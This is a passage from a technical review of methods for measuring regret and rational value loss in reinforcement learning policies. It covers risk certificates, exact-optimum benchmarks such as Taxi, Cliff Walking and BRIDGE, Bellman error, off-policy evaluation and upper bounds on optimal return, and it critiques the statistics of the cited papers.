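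With these settings, the largest possible discounted return is about 99 times $R_{\max}$. If the posterior equals the prior and all 100 episodes go into the certificate, the amount subtracted is 1.2% of that maximum for $\tau_{\min}=1$, 12% for $\tau_{\min}=100$ and 37% for $\tau_{\min}=1{,}000$. A divergence of 10 roughly doubles each figure. The actual amounts are somewhat higher because the algorithm reserves some episodes for fitting the posterior. These limits are informative, unlike the bound of 48.8 out of 10, but they depend heavily on $\tau_{\min}$, which is unknown. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly correlations between rewards die out, and they acknowledge that underestimating it makes the certificate overconfident.

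Their proof also seems flawed. The episodes come from one policy, the posterior's mean. To estimate another policy's return, the program weights each episode by how much more or less likely that policy was to produce it. Changing only the last action of a 500-step episode could halve its weight, and so halve the contribution of every earlier reward, but the proof allows for a change of less than 1% of a single reward. The program also normalises the weights, which can raise some above their true values. The paper's argument that clipping large weights is harmless doesn't cover this.

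A cruder argument avoids the first problem. Because the episodes are independent, an assessor can treat each as a single data point, with its weight capped at 1. With no divergence, the same calculation then gives a subtraction of about 16% of the maximum return. This figure needs no mixing parameter, so it is easier to defend than a smaller one that depends on an estimate of that parameter.

Any certificate of this type covers only the average over policies drawn from the posterior. The mean policy, which an engineer would probably deploy, could be worse. Each certificate may also fail with probability 10%. A million training steps produce 50 certificates, so someone who picks the best-looking one should divide $\delta$ by 50. This has little effect on the bound, because it raises the logarithm in the formula only from 2.6 to 6.6.

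In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) certify policies after training, without changing the training itself. They trained five policies for each of five simulated robots, froze them at three stages of training, and ran each frozen policy for 100 episodes. They used these data to fit a second network that predicts the return from a state. They then bounded this network's squared error using PAC-Bayes and compared the bound with the error on another 100 episodes. On a scale set by the maximum return, the simplest method gave a bound of 0.101 for one fully trained policy of a four-legged robot, and the error on the test episodes was 0.040.

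Tasdighi and colleagues tried to improve on this by using part of the data to choose a better prior, either with a single split or with six successive parts. In their full tables, the single split gave the tighter bound in 18 of 20 cases for fully trained policies on four of the five robots, although they describe the six-part method as giving the tightest bounds in general. With half-trained policies, the six-part bound could be far above the error. For a one-legged hopping robot, the bound was 2.850 and the error 0.155. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because states from the same episode share most of their future rewards. Tasdighi and colleagues keep only every third or fifth state, which reduces the dependence without removing it.

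The larger difficulty is that the bounds concern how predictable an agent's return is, which does not show whether a better action was available. A robot that lies still and earns nothing in every episode has a perfectly predictable return, so its certificate could be excellent. Predictability matters to an engineer who has already decided that the expected return is good enough.

A guaranteed return comes closer to a limit on irrationality, because subtracting it from the best achievable return gives an upper bound on regret. In the ten-step example, the maximum possible reward could be used as the best achievable return because the policy came close to that maximum. For a running robot, this substitution gives a loose bound. If the robot's certified return is 60 and the maximum is 99, its regret is at most 39. But if no policy could get more than 65, its regret is at most 5, and establishing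 that requires computing the best achievable return.

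## Experiments where the optimal action can be computed

In a small enough environment, an assessor can compute $Q^*$ for every state and action and see exactly how much value each of the agent's choices lost. Qian and colleagues did this in two textbook problems to test predictions from their theorems. Other researchers have found exact optima for shortened video games with millions of states, and for simulated machines they designed to have a known solution.

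### Taxi and Cliff Walking

In Taxi, the agent drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and takes them to a destination. The taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination combine into 500 states. The agent loses 1 point for each step, gains 20 for a delivery, and loses 10 for trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place. In Cliff Walking, the agent has to get from one bottom corner of a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns to the other, and the cells between those corners are a cliff. The grid has 48 states. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall.

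Neither problem has separate training and deployment versions, so Qian and colleagues created them by adding noise to training. With probability $\varepsilon$, the training environment replaces the agent's action with one drawn at random. They used noise levels of 0, 10, 30, 50 and 70%, and always deployed the agent without noise. The noisy dynamics are a weighted average of the original dynamics and purely random movement, so their Wasserstein distance from the original is exactly proportional to $\varepsilon$. These agents move from a harder environment to an easier one, which is the reverse of what a robot usually faces when it leaves its simulator.

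The agent was a deep Q-network with 128 hidden units, trained for 5,000 episodes. It explored entirely at random at first, and its exploration rate fell to 5% over the first 3,000 episodes. Each result is an average of five independent runs. The researchers computed the optimal values for both environments by backward induction, working from the last step to the first, and used them to calculate the rational risk gap.

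The reported results fully agree with all three hypotheses: regularisation lowers the gap, domain randomisation lowers it, and a larger shift raises it. An L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, reduced the gap in both Taxi and Cliff Walking. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, worked better in Taxi. Weight normalisation, which separates the length of each weight vector from its direction, worked better in Cliff Walking.

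### Reading the L2 results

The most detailed figures are for L2 penalties of different strengths, with the spread across runs after each average.

| L2 penalty | Taxi: gap | Taxi: reward | Cliff Walking: gap | Cliff Walking: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.34 ± 22.91 | −42.84 ± 7.83 | 206.67 ± 26.50 | −96.34 ± 27.72 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 15.06 ± 5.71 | −16.16 ± 7.53 | 150.13 ± 18.08 | −43.24 ± 15.60 |
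| $10^{-4}$ | 17.24 ± 5.66 | −18.08 ± 6.85 | 204.48 ± 24.52 | −41.86 ± 9.41 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 26.95 ± 25.04 | −13.54 ± 4.04 | 167.81 ± 12.83 | −41.74 ± 10.03 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 19.31 ± 6.79 | −15.02 ± 4.80 | 206.66 ± 46.32 | −41.84 ± 24.97 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 16.16 ± 5.55 | −22.18 ± 4.54 | 162.72 ± 16.84 | −41.18 ± 13.08 |

The strongest penalty gave the smallest gap in both tasks. In Taxi the gap fell by more than half, but the runs without a penalty varied so much that the ranges overlap. If the spreads are standard deviations over five runs, Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, gives a p-value of about 0.12 for Taxi and about 0.006 for Cliff Walking. The Cliff Walking value rises to about 0.03 after a correction for picking the best of five settings. This is fair evidence for an effect in Cliff Walking and weak evidence in Taxi.

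In Cliff Walking, penalties of $10^{-3}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$ lowered the gap, while $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$ barely changed it. The weakest penalty did nearly as well as the strongest, even though it is a ten-thousandth of the size and barely constrains the network. If penalties work by limiting complexity, as hypothesized, their effect should fade as they get weaker. With five runs per setting, it's hard to know whether this uneven pattern is real.

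Qian and colleagues report correlations of −0.32 to −0.56 between gap and reward, calculated separately for each setting. They call these correlations strong, but the two quantities share only 10 to 31% of their variance. If each coefficient was calculated from five runs, none is significant at the 5% level, which would require a magnitude of at least 0.88. When settings are compared with each other, the relation can reverse. Among the five penalised settings in Taxi, the one with the largest gap has the best reward, and the one with the second-largest gap has the second-best.

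### From the gap back to the risk

All these comparisons use the gap as their outcome, although computing the gap requires computing the expected risk first. If the rewards are average returns in deployment, we can roughly estimate that risk in Cliff Walking. The shortest safe path takes 13 steps, so the best achievable return without noise is −13. Expected risk equals regret, so it is about 83 for the plain network and between 28 and 30 for every penalised one. By this estimate, every penalty removed about two-thirds of the risk, including the weakest one and the two that hardly changed the gap.

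The plain network's gap of 207 is also much larger than its reconstructed risk of 83. Since neither the expected nor the empirical risk can be negative, the empirical risk in training must be around 290. The gap then mostly reflects how badly the final policy would act in states left over from earlier training.

Qian and colleagues write that all their setups ran reasonably well in terms of reward, which seems generous. In their version of Cliff Walking, a fall ends the episode, so an agent that stepped off the cliff on its first move would score −100, and the plain network averaged −96. In Taxi, a competent agent usually finishes with a positive score, and no setting came close to a positive score.

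The theory also assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Dividing the Cliff Walking rewards by 100 gives them a range of width 1 and reduces the plain network's gap to about 2.1. With 5,000 episodes and a horizon of at least 13 steps, the theorem's sampling term alone allows a gap of 27 at 95% confidence. Even a gap ten times as large as the one observed would have satisfied the bound, so the experiments test whether the gap grows or shrinks, not whether the bound holds.

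### Does a larger shift make the agent less rational?

In the main experiment, the gap rose with the level of training noise in both tasks, and Qian and colleagues conclude that environment shifts harm rationality. But the noise changes both the agent and the training values used to measure its losses. If the environment replaces 70% of actions, a wrong choice matters directly only in the other 30% of cases, so the loss measured with those values is smaller.

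In a one-step task, for example, suppose one action earns 1, the other earns 0, and the policy always takes the worse one, so its deployment risk is 1. In training with noise $\varepsilon$, the better action is worth $1 - \varepsilon/2$ and the worse one $\varepsilon/2$, so the empirical risk is $1 - \varepsilon$ and the gap is $\varepsilon$. The gap rises from 0 to 0.7 across the five noise levels while the policy stays the same. When the empirical risk is the larger of the two, the same effect reduces the gap. An assessor who wants to know whether noisy training made the agent worse needs to look at the expected risk.

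The shift from training to deployment should cause some loss. With moderate noise, an agent that had learned the training version of Cliff Walking perfectly would walk one or two rows further from the edge. In deployment, its path would take 15 or 17 steps instead of 13, which loses 2 or 4 points. The plain network's risk is 83, so most of its loss probably has another cause, such as incomplete learning.

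The appendix repeats the experiment with the variant of the risk that averages over the states an optimal policy would visit. It reports a *negative* correlation between the gap and the shift and calls this consistent with the main results, although taken literally it contradicts them. This is probably a slip, because in the February 2026 version Qian and colleagues used this variant as their main measure and reported a positive correlation, and the appendix of that version has *rationality*, rather than the gap, falling as the shift grows. If the correlation really is negative, the third hypothesis fails when the risk is averaged over these states instead.

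Domain randomisation reduced the gap in both tasks, most clearly in Cliff Walking. It is not obvious how this differs from the shift that is supposed to do harm. The instructions for Qian and colleagues' code use training on Cliff Walking with 30% random actions as the example of domain randomisation, but 30% random actions is also one of the shift levels. Whether such noise counts as helpful or harmful depends on the comparison, and the deployment environment has no noise for training to prepare the agent for.

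### Solving shortened video games

Two grids with at most 500 states provide limited evidence for claims about deep reinforcement learning. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduces BRIDGE, a collection of 155 environments commonly used as benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 MiniGrid mazes. The researchers wrote a program that lists every reachable state of each environment, with the reward and next state for every action. Some environments have tens of millions of states or more. To keep the lists manageable, the researchers limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. They also included only deterministic environments, in which an action taken in a given state always has the same result.

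They then trained PPO and a deep Q-network for five million steps in each environment and checked whether the resulting policy reached the optimal return.

| Algorithm | Environments where it reached the optimum | Share of 155 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95 | 61% |
| Deep Q-network | 117 | 75% |
| At least one of the two | 119 | 77% |

Deep reinforcement learning often produces policies with zero regret, at least in short deterministic games, but in 36 of these games neither algorithm did. This count doesn't measure how far the failures fell short, because a policy that misses the optimum by one point counts the same as one that scores nothing.

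Laidlaw and colleagues also used the exact values to look for what separates the successes from the failures. They calculated how much each action is worth if the agent acts at random afterwards. Always taking the action with the highest such value was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO reached the optimum in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Assuming random play after the next move can still give useful information about that move. When the robot in the corridor is one step from the door with three steps left, both directions have a $Q^*$ of 1. If its later moves are random, stepping toward the door is still worth 1, but stepping away is worth only 1/4, because the robot then needs two lucky moves to reach the door. Random play can mislead when one wrong move ruins a good plan. Suppose the robot can take a sure reward of 1, or enter a bridge where four further correct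 moves, each a choice between two, lead to a reward of 10. With random moves, it would cross the bridge one time in sixteen, so entering looks worth only 0.625. If the robot plans one more move ahead before assuming random play, entering looks worth 1.25, so it correctly enters the bridge.

This idea leads to an algorithm called GORP. At each step, GORP tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions, completes the episode $m$ times with random actions after each sequence, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With $A$ actions available, the effective horizon $H$ is the smallest value of $k + \log_A m$ for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. In an episode of $T$ steps, GORP needs about $T^2 A^H$ steps of experience. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Both deep learning algorithms solved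 that task in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case bound is around $10^{25}$.

Across BRIDGE, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed. The amount a deep Q-network needed was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. The effective-horizon bound was typically off by a factor of 31, which is close by the standards of the field, while the worst-case bound was off by a factor of 72 billion. This is a much harder test than any applied to the rational risk bound, because Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the bounds themselves and compared them with results from many environments.

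A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the approach to environments where chance affects the outcome. An agent there can't repeat a fixed sequence of moves, so the algorithm, SQIRL, fits a function to the results of random play and uses it to estimate values in states it has not seen. Its performance was about as similar to that of PPO and the deep Q-network as theirs was to each other's, although it failed in some environments where one of them succeeded.

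### Building a task around its solution

Listing every state is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing the optimal value function first and then constructing an environment in which it is optimal.

A one-dimensional case shows the method. A cart is at distance $s$ from its target, and each step costs $s^2 + a^2$, where $a$ is the push the agent gives it. The cart then moves to $f(s) + a$ plus some random noise. The designer decides that the lowest achievable future cost should be $2s^2$ plus a constant for the noise, with a discount factor of 0.9, and looks for an $f$ that makes it true. Leaving out the constant, the Bellman equation requires

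$$2s^2 = s^2 + \min_a\left[a^2 + 0.9 \times 2\,(f(s)+a)^2\right].$$

The minimum is $\tfrac{9}{14} f(s)^2$, and the best push is $a^* = -\tfrac{9}{14} f(s)$. The equation therefore holds whenever $f(s)^2 = \tfrac{14}{9}s^2$, meaning that an unattended cart drifts to about 1.25 times its distance. Any other push loses exactly $2.8\,(a - a^*)^2$, so this formula gives the assessor the rational value loss of every action at every position.

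The equation fixes the size of $f(s)$ but not its sign. In several dimensions, the designer can make the dynamics as complicated as desired by rotating the drift differently at each state, while the optimal values stay simple. Ibrahim and colleagues use this freedom to generate families of tasks, including some with jointed arms. They compare policies under identical sequences of random noise, so that no policy ranks higher because its noise was more favorable.

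Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, package each task with its hidden solution and a certificate, which anyone can recheck, that the prescribed action satisfies the Bellman equation exactly and that no other action does better. They extend the method to tasks modelled on quadrotors in non-Gaussian gusts, and to optimal policies that switch abruptly between actions. They warn that a task designed in continuous time changes when a simulator divides it into discrete steps, so they make exact comparisons only in tasks designed in discrete time.

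Ouerdane and colleagues separate ignorance from irrationality in tasks with hidden information by computing the optimum for an agent that has only the history of observations and actions. For linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, they separately calculate how much the missing information raises the cost. This resembles the split between loss from ignorance and avoidable loss, but here the environment is known and only its current state is hidden.

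### Where exact measurement stops

When the optimal action can be computed, an assessor can check whether a trained policy is optimal, which of its actions lose points, and whether a proposed measure of rationality tracks the loss it is meant to measure. However, the environments where this is possible differ from most deployments in ways that affect the results.

Full-length Atari games are too large to tabulate, so for seven of them Laidlaw and colleagues could only compare GORP's scores with those of the two deep learning algorithms. GORP beat both in two games and at least one of them in three more, but nobody knows how far any of the three algorithms was from the optimum.

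A more important limitation is that these experiments reveal little about how agents act in unfamiliar states. Cliff Walking has only 48 states, and during 5,000 noisy episodes an agent can visit each reachable one many times. It seldom has to act in a state unlike any it has seen, which is what makes deployment dangerous for a neural network. BRIDGE has far more states, but its episodes are deterministic and begin from a fixed start, so a network can reach the optimum by learning one sequence of moves. A network with zero regret from that start could still act badly one cell to the side. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not capture generalisation from familiar states to similar ones.

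Designers can build large, continuous tasks with known solutions by choosing the value function first, but they choose one that is mathematically convenient. A learning algorithm that comes within 1% of the optimum when the value function is smooth and bowl-shaped may do far worse in traffic, where nobody has a formula for the value function. These tasks can still reveal a bad algorithm, since there is little reason to trust an algorithm elsewhere if it fails on a smooth, bowl-shaped function.

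Environments where the optimal action can be computed are also useful for testing regret estimators, and this use depends less on how closely they resemble the real task. If the real task is too big to solve, an assessor who wants to estimate regret from samples can first try the estimator on a task where the true regret is known. An estimator that gives a regret of 5 when the true figure is 80 shouldn't be relied on for a task where its estimates can't be checked.

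## Estimating a deep policy's loss from data

For most deep policies, we can't compute $Q^*$, so we can't directly calculate how much value an action lost. Qian and colleagues suggest using the agent's own learned values instead, but then an agent that acts on inaccurate values looks perfect. It works better to estimate the policy's return and the best return any policy could get separately, then take the difference as the regret.

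### Scoring an agent by its own values

In their Definition 12, Qian and colleagues take the formula for empirical risk and replace the optimal values with the learned values $\hat{Q}_h$. They call the result the rational value metric:

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\mathrm{ALG}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[\max_{a}\hat{Q}_h(s_h^t,a) - \hat{Q}_h(s_h^t,a_h^t)\right].$$

As before, $a_h^t$ is the action the final policy would take in the training state $s_h^t$.

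Corollary 4 assumes that no learned value is further than $\varepsilon$ from the optimal value in the training environment. The difference between two learned values is then wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the sum of $H$ such differences by at most $2H\varepsilon$. The distance between the deployment risk and the metric is therefore at most the bound of Theorem 3 plus $2H\varepsilon$. (The published proof adds a non-negative term inside an absolute value, which can shrink it, but this shorter argument gives the same result.)

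For a greedy agent, such as an ordinary deep Q-network, the two terms in the bracket are equal at every state, so the metric is zero no matter how wrong the values are. In the guessing task, the metric is zero for a network that always gives A the highest value, even though that network loses 10 points on every picture of B.

The agent in the paper's experiments is almost as extreme. On average, a softmax policy falls short of its own best value by at most the temperature times the logarithm of the number of actions. With a temperature of $10^{-7}$ and four actions, this bound is about $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ per step. The plain network in Cliff Walking had an estimated risk of 83, but its score on the metric would have been less than 0.0002 even over 1,000 steps.

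The metric can detect an agent that fails to act on its own estimates, for instance because one network chooses the actions and another estimates their values. For a greedy agent, the guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$. Suppose a task has ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and every other term in Corollary 4 is zero. The bound is then below 10, the largest possible regret, only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1 requires an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.05, so every learned value would have to be accurate to within 0.5% of the largest possible return.

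### From value error to regret

A classical argument links value error to regret directly. Let $\hat{a}$ be the action with the highest learned value at a state and $a^*$ the best action there. Then

$$Q^*(s,a^*) \leq \hat{Q}(s,a^*) + \varepsilon \leq \hat{Q}(s,\hat{a}) + \varepsilon \leq Q^*(s,\hat{a}) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the agent's preference for $\hat{a}$. Each action therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$. Regret is the sum of these losses over the episode, so it is at most $2H\varepsilon$. With discounting, the limit is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ (Belomestny, Levin and colleagues, 2021, *UVIP*), which is $200\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

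This argument makes most of Corollary 4 unnecessary for a greedy agent. If $\varepsilon$ measures the error against the deployment values, $2H\varepsilon$ already bounds the deployment risk. If it measures the error against the training values, one correction is needed. The proof of Theorem 1 shows that the optimal values of the two environments differ by at most $(H-h)L_s w$ at step $h$, where $w$ is the shift in dynamics. Adding this to $\varepsilon$ at each step gives

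$$\mathcal{R}(\hat\pi) \leq 2H\varepsilon + H(H-1)L_s w.$$

Corollary 4 has the same first term, a larger version of the second, and further terms for changed starting states, policy drift, complexity and sampling. These further terms are useful only if $\varepsilon$ is known for the states visited in training but not for other states. The proof of Corollary 4 requires $\varepsilon$ only for the states visited in training.

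Du, Yang and Wang (2024) prove in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* that the factor $H$ is unavoidable. They use a tree in which one of two actions at each level earns a small reward and the other earns nothing. Suppose the tree has ten levels and the right action earns 0.1. An estimate halfway between the two optimal values is wrong by 0.05 for each action, but it makes them look equally good. An agent that breaks every tie the wrong way earns 0 instead of 1, so it loses $2H\varepsilon$, with $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The paper also shows that collecting experience doesn't easily help, because in a harder version of the tree the number of samples needed to reduce the loss to $H\varepsilon/k$ grows exponentially with $k$.

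The bound guarantees a low loss when the value error $\varepsilon$ is small enough, but a large $\varepsilon$ doesn't show that a policy is bad. For example, adding 50 to every learned value makes $\varepsilon$ large without changing any of the policy's choices.

### Bellman error and value error

Measuring $\varepsilon$ directly requires $Q^*$, so researchers often turn to the Bellman error, which is the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation when the learned values replace the optimal ones:

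$$\hat{Q}_h(s,a) - \left(r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\max_{a'}\hat{Q}_{h+1}(s',a')\right).$$

The Bellman error is zero everywhere for the optimal values. It also seems measurable from recorded data, because each step includes a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

If the Bellman error were at most $b$ at every state, action and step, a greedy agent's regret would be at most $2Hb$. The errors add up backward from the last step, so the agent's estimate of the starting state's value is within $Hb$ of the optimal value. The agent also takes the actions its estimate assumes, so the estimate is within $Hb$ of the agent's expected return. But this argument only works if the error is bounded at every state, and data cover only some states.

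Suppose a robot at a junction can turn right, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or left, which leads into a room with no reward. The data include both turns but nothing that happens inside the room. A network that values both the left turn and the room at 10 satisfies the Bellman equation exactly on every recorded step. Its value error is 10, so the robot turns left and earns 0 instead of 1.

In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove that if the data leave out any state-action pair that a fixed policy can reach from the recorded ones, infinitely many wrong value functions for that policy satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the data.

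Even with complete data, a small Bellman error doesn't guarantee accurate values, because errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. If every learned value is 100 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, the left side is 100 too high and the right side is 99 too high, so the Bellman error is only 1. Fujimoto and colleagues show that an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

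They also tested this on five simulated robots, using two ways of learning the values of an expert policy. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts a network to reduce the Bellman error directly. Fitted Q-evaluation repeatedly fits the network to targets that an earlier copy of it produced. The data came either from the expert itself or from increasingly noisy versions of it. For the humanoid robot, with value error as a fraction of the average true value, the results were:

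| Data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Bellman residual minimisation | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Expert | Fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Noisiest | Bellman residual minimisation | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Noisiest | Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest data, fitted Q-evaluation had nearly 7,000 times the Bellman error of Bellman residual minimisation but less than a sixth of its value error. Bellman residual minimisation had a much lower Bellman error on noisy data than on expert data, but its value error was ten times as high. The two errors correlated strongly when Fujimoto and colleagues looked at one algorithm at a time on the expert's own data, so Bellman error may still help an engineer follow a single training run.

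These robots were deterministic, so the researchers avoided another problem, which arises when outcomes are random. If an action earns 0 or 1 with equal probability and then the episode ends, a learned value of 0.5 is exactly right. But each recorded reward differs from that value by 0.5, so the average squared mismatch in the data is 0.25 even though the true Bellman error is zero. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) avoids this by fitting a regression that predicts the right side of the Bellman equation and comparing the learned values with the prediction. The regression searches a limited set of functions built from candidate models of the environment, and the paper's guarantee requires the true environment to be one of those models.

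More recent work mostly ranks value functions without measuring how wrong they are. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) notes that the errors of competing value functions can't be measured directly from held-out data. One method it discusses compares the value functions in pairs and uses them to test one another. A tournament can pick the best of ten value functions, but all ten may be far from the truth, so the winner's rank doesn't bound $\varepsilon$.

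### Running the policy

The policy's own return is the easier of the two parts of regret to estimate, because we can run the policy many times in the deployment environment and average the returns.

Suppose the task has ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and 400 trials give an average return of 7.2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval is $7.2 \pm 1.96 \times 1.5/\sqrt{400}$, or about 7.05 to 7.35. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider interval:

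$$7.2 \pm 10\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 400}} \approx 7.2 \pm 0.68,$$

or 6.52 to 7.88. The wider interval is safer because the narrow one trusts the spread seen in the trials, which can miss rare disasters. If one episode in 1,000 costs 1,000 points, the true average is a full point lower than it would otherwise be, but 400 trials have a 67% chance of including no such episode. Hoeffding's interval would have to allow for a loss of that size from the start, and would be about 100 times as wide.

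The regret is at most $10 - 6.52 = 3.48$, since no policy can earn more than 10. It is lower if the best policy earns less than 10.

### Off-policy evaluation

Running a policy just to test it can be too dangerous or expensive. Hospitals, for example, can't try out a treatment policy on hundreds of patients to see whether it works. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from records of another policy, called the behaviour policy.

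The basic method is importance sampling. It multiplies each recorded return by a weight equal to the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy would. Episodes typical of the new policy count for more, and the average of the weighted returns is correct in expectation. But the weight is a product with one factor per step, so its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

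Suppose the behaviour policy picked one of two actions at random at each step and the new policy is deterministic. After ten steps, only one recorded episode in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout. That episode gets a weight of 1,024 and the others get zero, so about five of 5,000 episodes contribute to the estimate. With twenty steps, only one in about a million matches. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that this is strange, because random data contain many examples of every action and a moderately large dataset ought to be enough.

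Less extreme policies have the same problem at longer horizons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests several estimators on a simulated programme that gives some families extra visits, with a known exact answer. For the families in greatest need, the behaviour policy makes a visit with probability 0.6 and the new policy with probability 0.9. In that state, each step multiplies the average squared weight by $0.9^2/0.6 + 0.1^2/0.4 = 1.375$. Across the five states, this factor ranges from 1.06 to 1.64. At 1.375 per step, the average squared weight is about 163 after 16 steps, so by a common rule of thumb 500 recorded episodes give an effective sample size of about three. After 64 steps, the longest horizon the survey tests, the average squared weight is about 700 million.

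An obvious fix is to weight each reward only by the actions taken up to that point. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) finds that this doesn't always lower the variance and gives conditions under which it does. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) instead weights each step by how much more often its state and action would occur under the new policy than under the one that collected the data. These weights don't multiply over the episode, but they have to be estimated without knowing the environment's dynamics. That's manageable in a grid with 48 states, but with camera images it requires assumptions about how similar states behave.

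Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, according to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), no method can avoid exponential growth in large state spaces in general. Recent work therefore looks for assumptions strong enough to help. For instance, *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the value is a sum of separate functions of a few state variables. Under its conditions, a few long recordings are enough, because longer recordings shrink the error and raise the probability that the bound holds. The value of a real robot's state may not have this form.

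Deployment logs can also lack the data needed to estimate regret. A frozen greedy policy takes one action in each state, so its logs are ideal for estimating its own return but contain nothing about what the other actions would have earned. To estimate regret from logs, an assessor needs logs from a behaviour policy that sometimes took other actions.

### Upper bounds on the best achievable return

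If an assessor finds a policy with a higher return than the agent's, the regret is at least the difference between the two returns. A failed search is only weak evidence that the regret is small, because the search may have missed a better policy. To bound the regret from above, the assessor needs an upper bound on the return of any policy.

One way to get an upper bound on the optimal return is to let a planner see the future before choosing. Such a planner can do at least as well as any real policy, so its average return is at least the optimum. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) describes the procedure for a problem of minimising costs: simulate many complete sequences of chance events, solve each one as a problem without uncertainty, and average the results.

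Suppose an agent must choose between two doors without seeing what is behind them. Each door has a prize worth 1 behind it with probability 1/2, independently of the other, so the best achievable expected return is 0.5. A planner that can see through the doors gets a prize unless both rooms are empty, so it averages 0.75, which is a valid but loose upper bound on the agent's best expected return.

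Researchers tighten the bound by penalizing the planner for its foresight. The penalty for going through a door is the value of the room behind it minus the average value of the rooms that could have been there. For an agent that can't see the future, the penalty averages zero because good and bad luck cancel out, so it can't push the bound below the true optimum. If the penalty is computed from the optimal values, it removes the planner's advantage completely and the bound is exactly 0.5.

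The optimal values are unknown, but an approximation also works, and Belomestny and colleagues use the values of the policy being assessed. Suppose that policy finds the prize only 80% of the time when it is in the right room. Its values are then 0.8 for a prize room, 0 for an empty room and 0.4 for an unopened door. The method therefore subtracts 0.4 from the planner's return for entering a prize room and adds 0.4 for entering an empty one. The planner now gets $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ from a prize room and $0 + 0.4 = 0.4$ from an empty one. At least one room has a prize with probability 3/4, so the planner averages $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.55$. The policy's own return is 0.4, so the method gives an upper bound of 0.15 on its regret, compared with a true regret of 0.1.

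Belomestny and colleagues repeat this calculation from state to state until it converges. The method makes no assumption about how the policy was trained, and it gives an optimal policy a limit of zero. For other policies the limit can be loose. It is guaranteed to be at most $1 + 2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest true loss at any state, which is 19 times for a discount factor of 0.9 and 199 times for 0.99.

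The method also needs a simulator that can simulate any action from any state. In large tasks it computes the bound only at sampled states and interpolates between them, which adds error. The bound applies to the simulator, so if a real robot has more grip than the simulated one, the best real policy may beat the bound.

In the example with 400 trials, there is at most a 2.5% chance that the policy's true return is below 6.52. If a relaxation gives an upper bound of 7.8 on any policy's average return, with the same chance of error, then the regret is at most 1.28 with 95% confidence, much lower than the limit of 3.48 from the maximum reward.

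Estimating the best achievable return without a simulator is harder. *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for it from logged data alone. The main obstacle is the maximum in the Bellman equation. If two actions are both worth 0.5 and each is estimated with a standard error of 0.1, the higher estimate averages about 0.56, and this kind of bias can pass from one step to the next. When two actions are nearly tied, a little noise can also change which one looks best. The paper replaces the maximum with a softmax throughout the calculation, then corrects for errors in the estimated quantities. The intervals are useful for assessing regret because they don't require finding a near-optimal policy first.

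The method has been applied to bike repositioning and to an AI agent's use of tools. But the theory covers only finite sets of states and actions, and its guarantee is approximate, though it improves with more data. The theory also assumes that an agent following any policy can eventually reach every state from every other state. Even Taxi fails this assumption, because a policy can keep the taxi in one cell forever.

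### Policy certificates

Before each episode, the algorithm in *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) outputs the policy it will use, an interval for that policy's expected return, and an upper bound on how far the policy is from optimal. A doctor or engineer can step in if the bound is too high. With probability $1-\delta$, the intervals and bounds are correct in every episode. Always outputting the largest possible loss as the bound would meet this condition, so the definition also limits either the number of episodes with a large bound or the sum of the bounds over all episodes.

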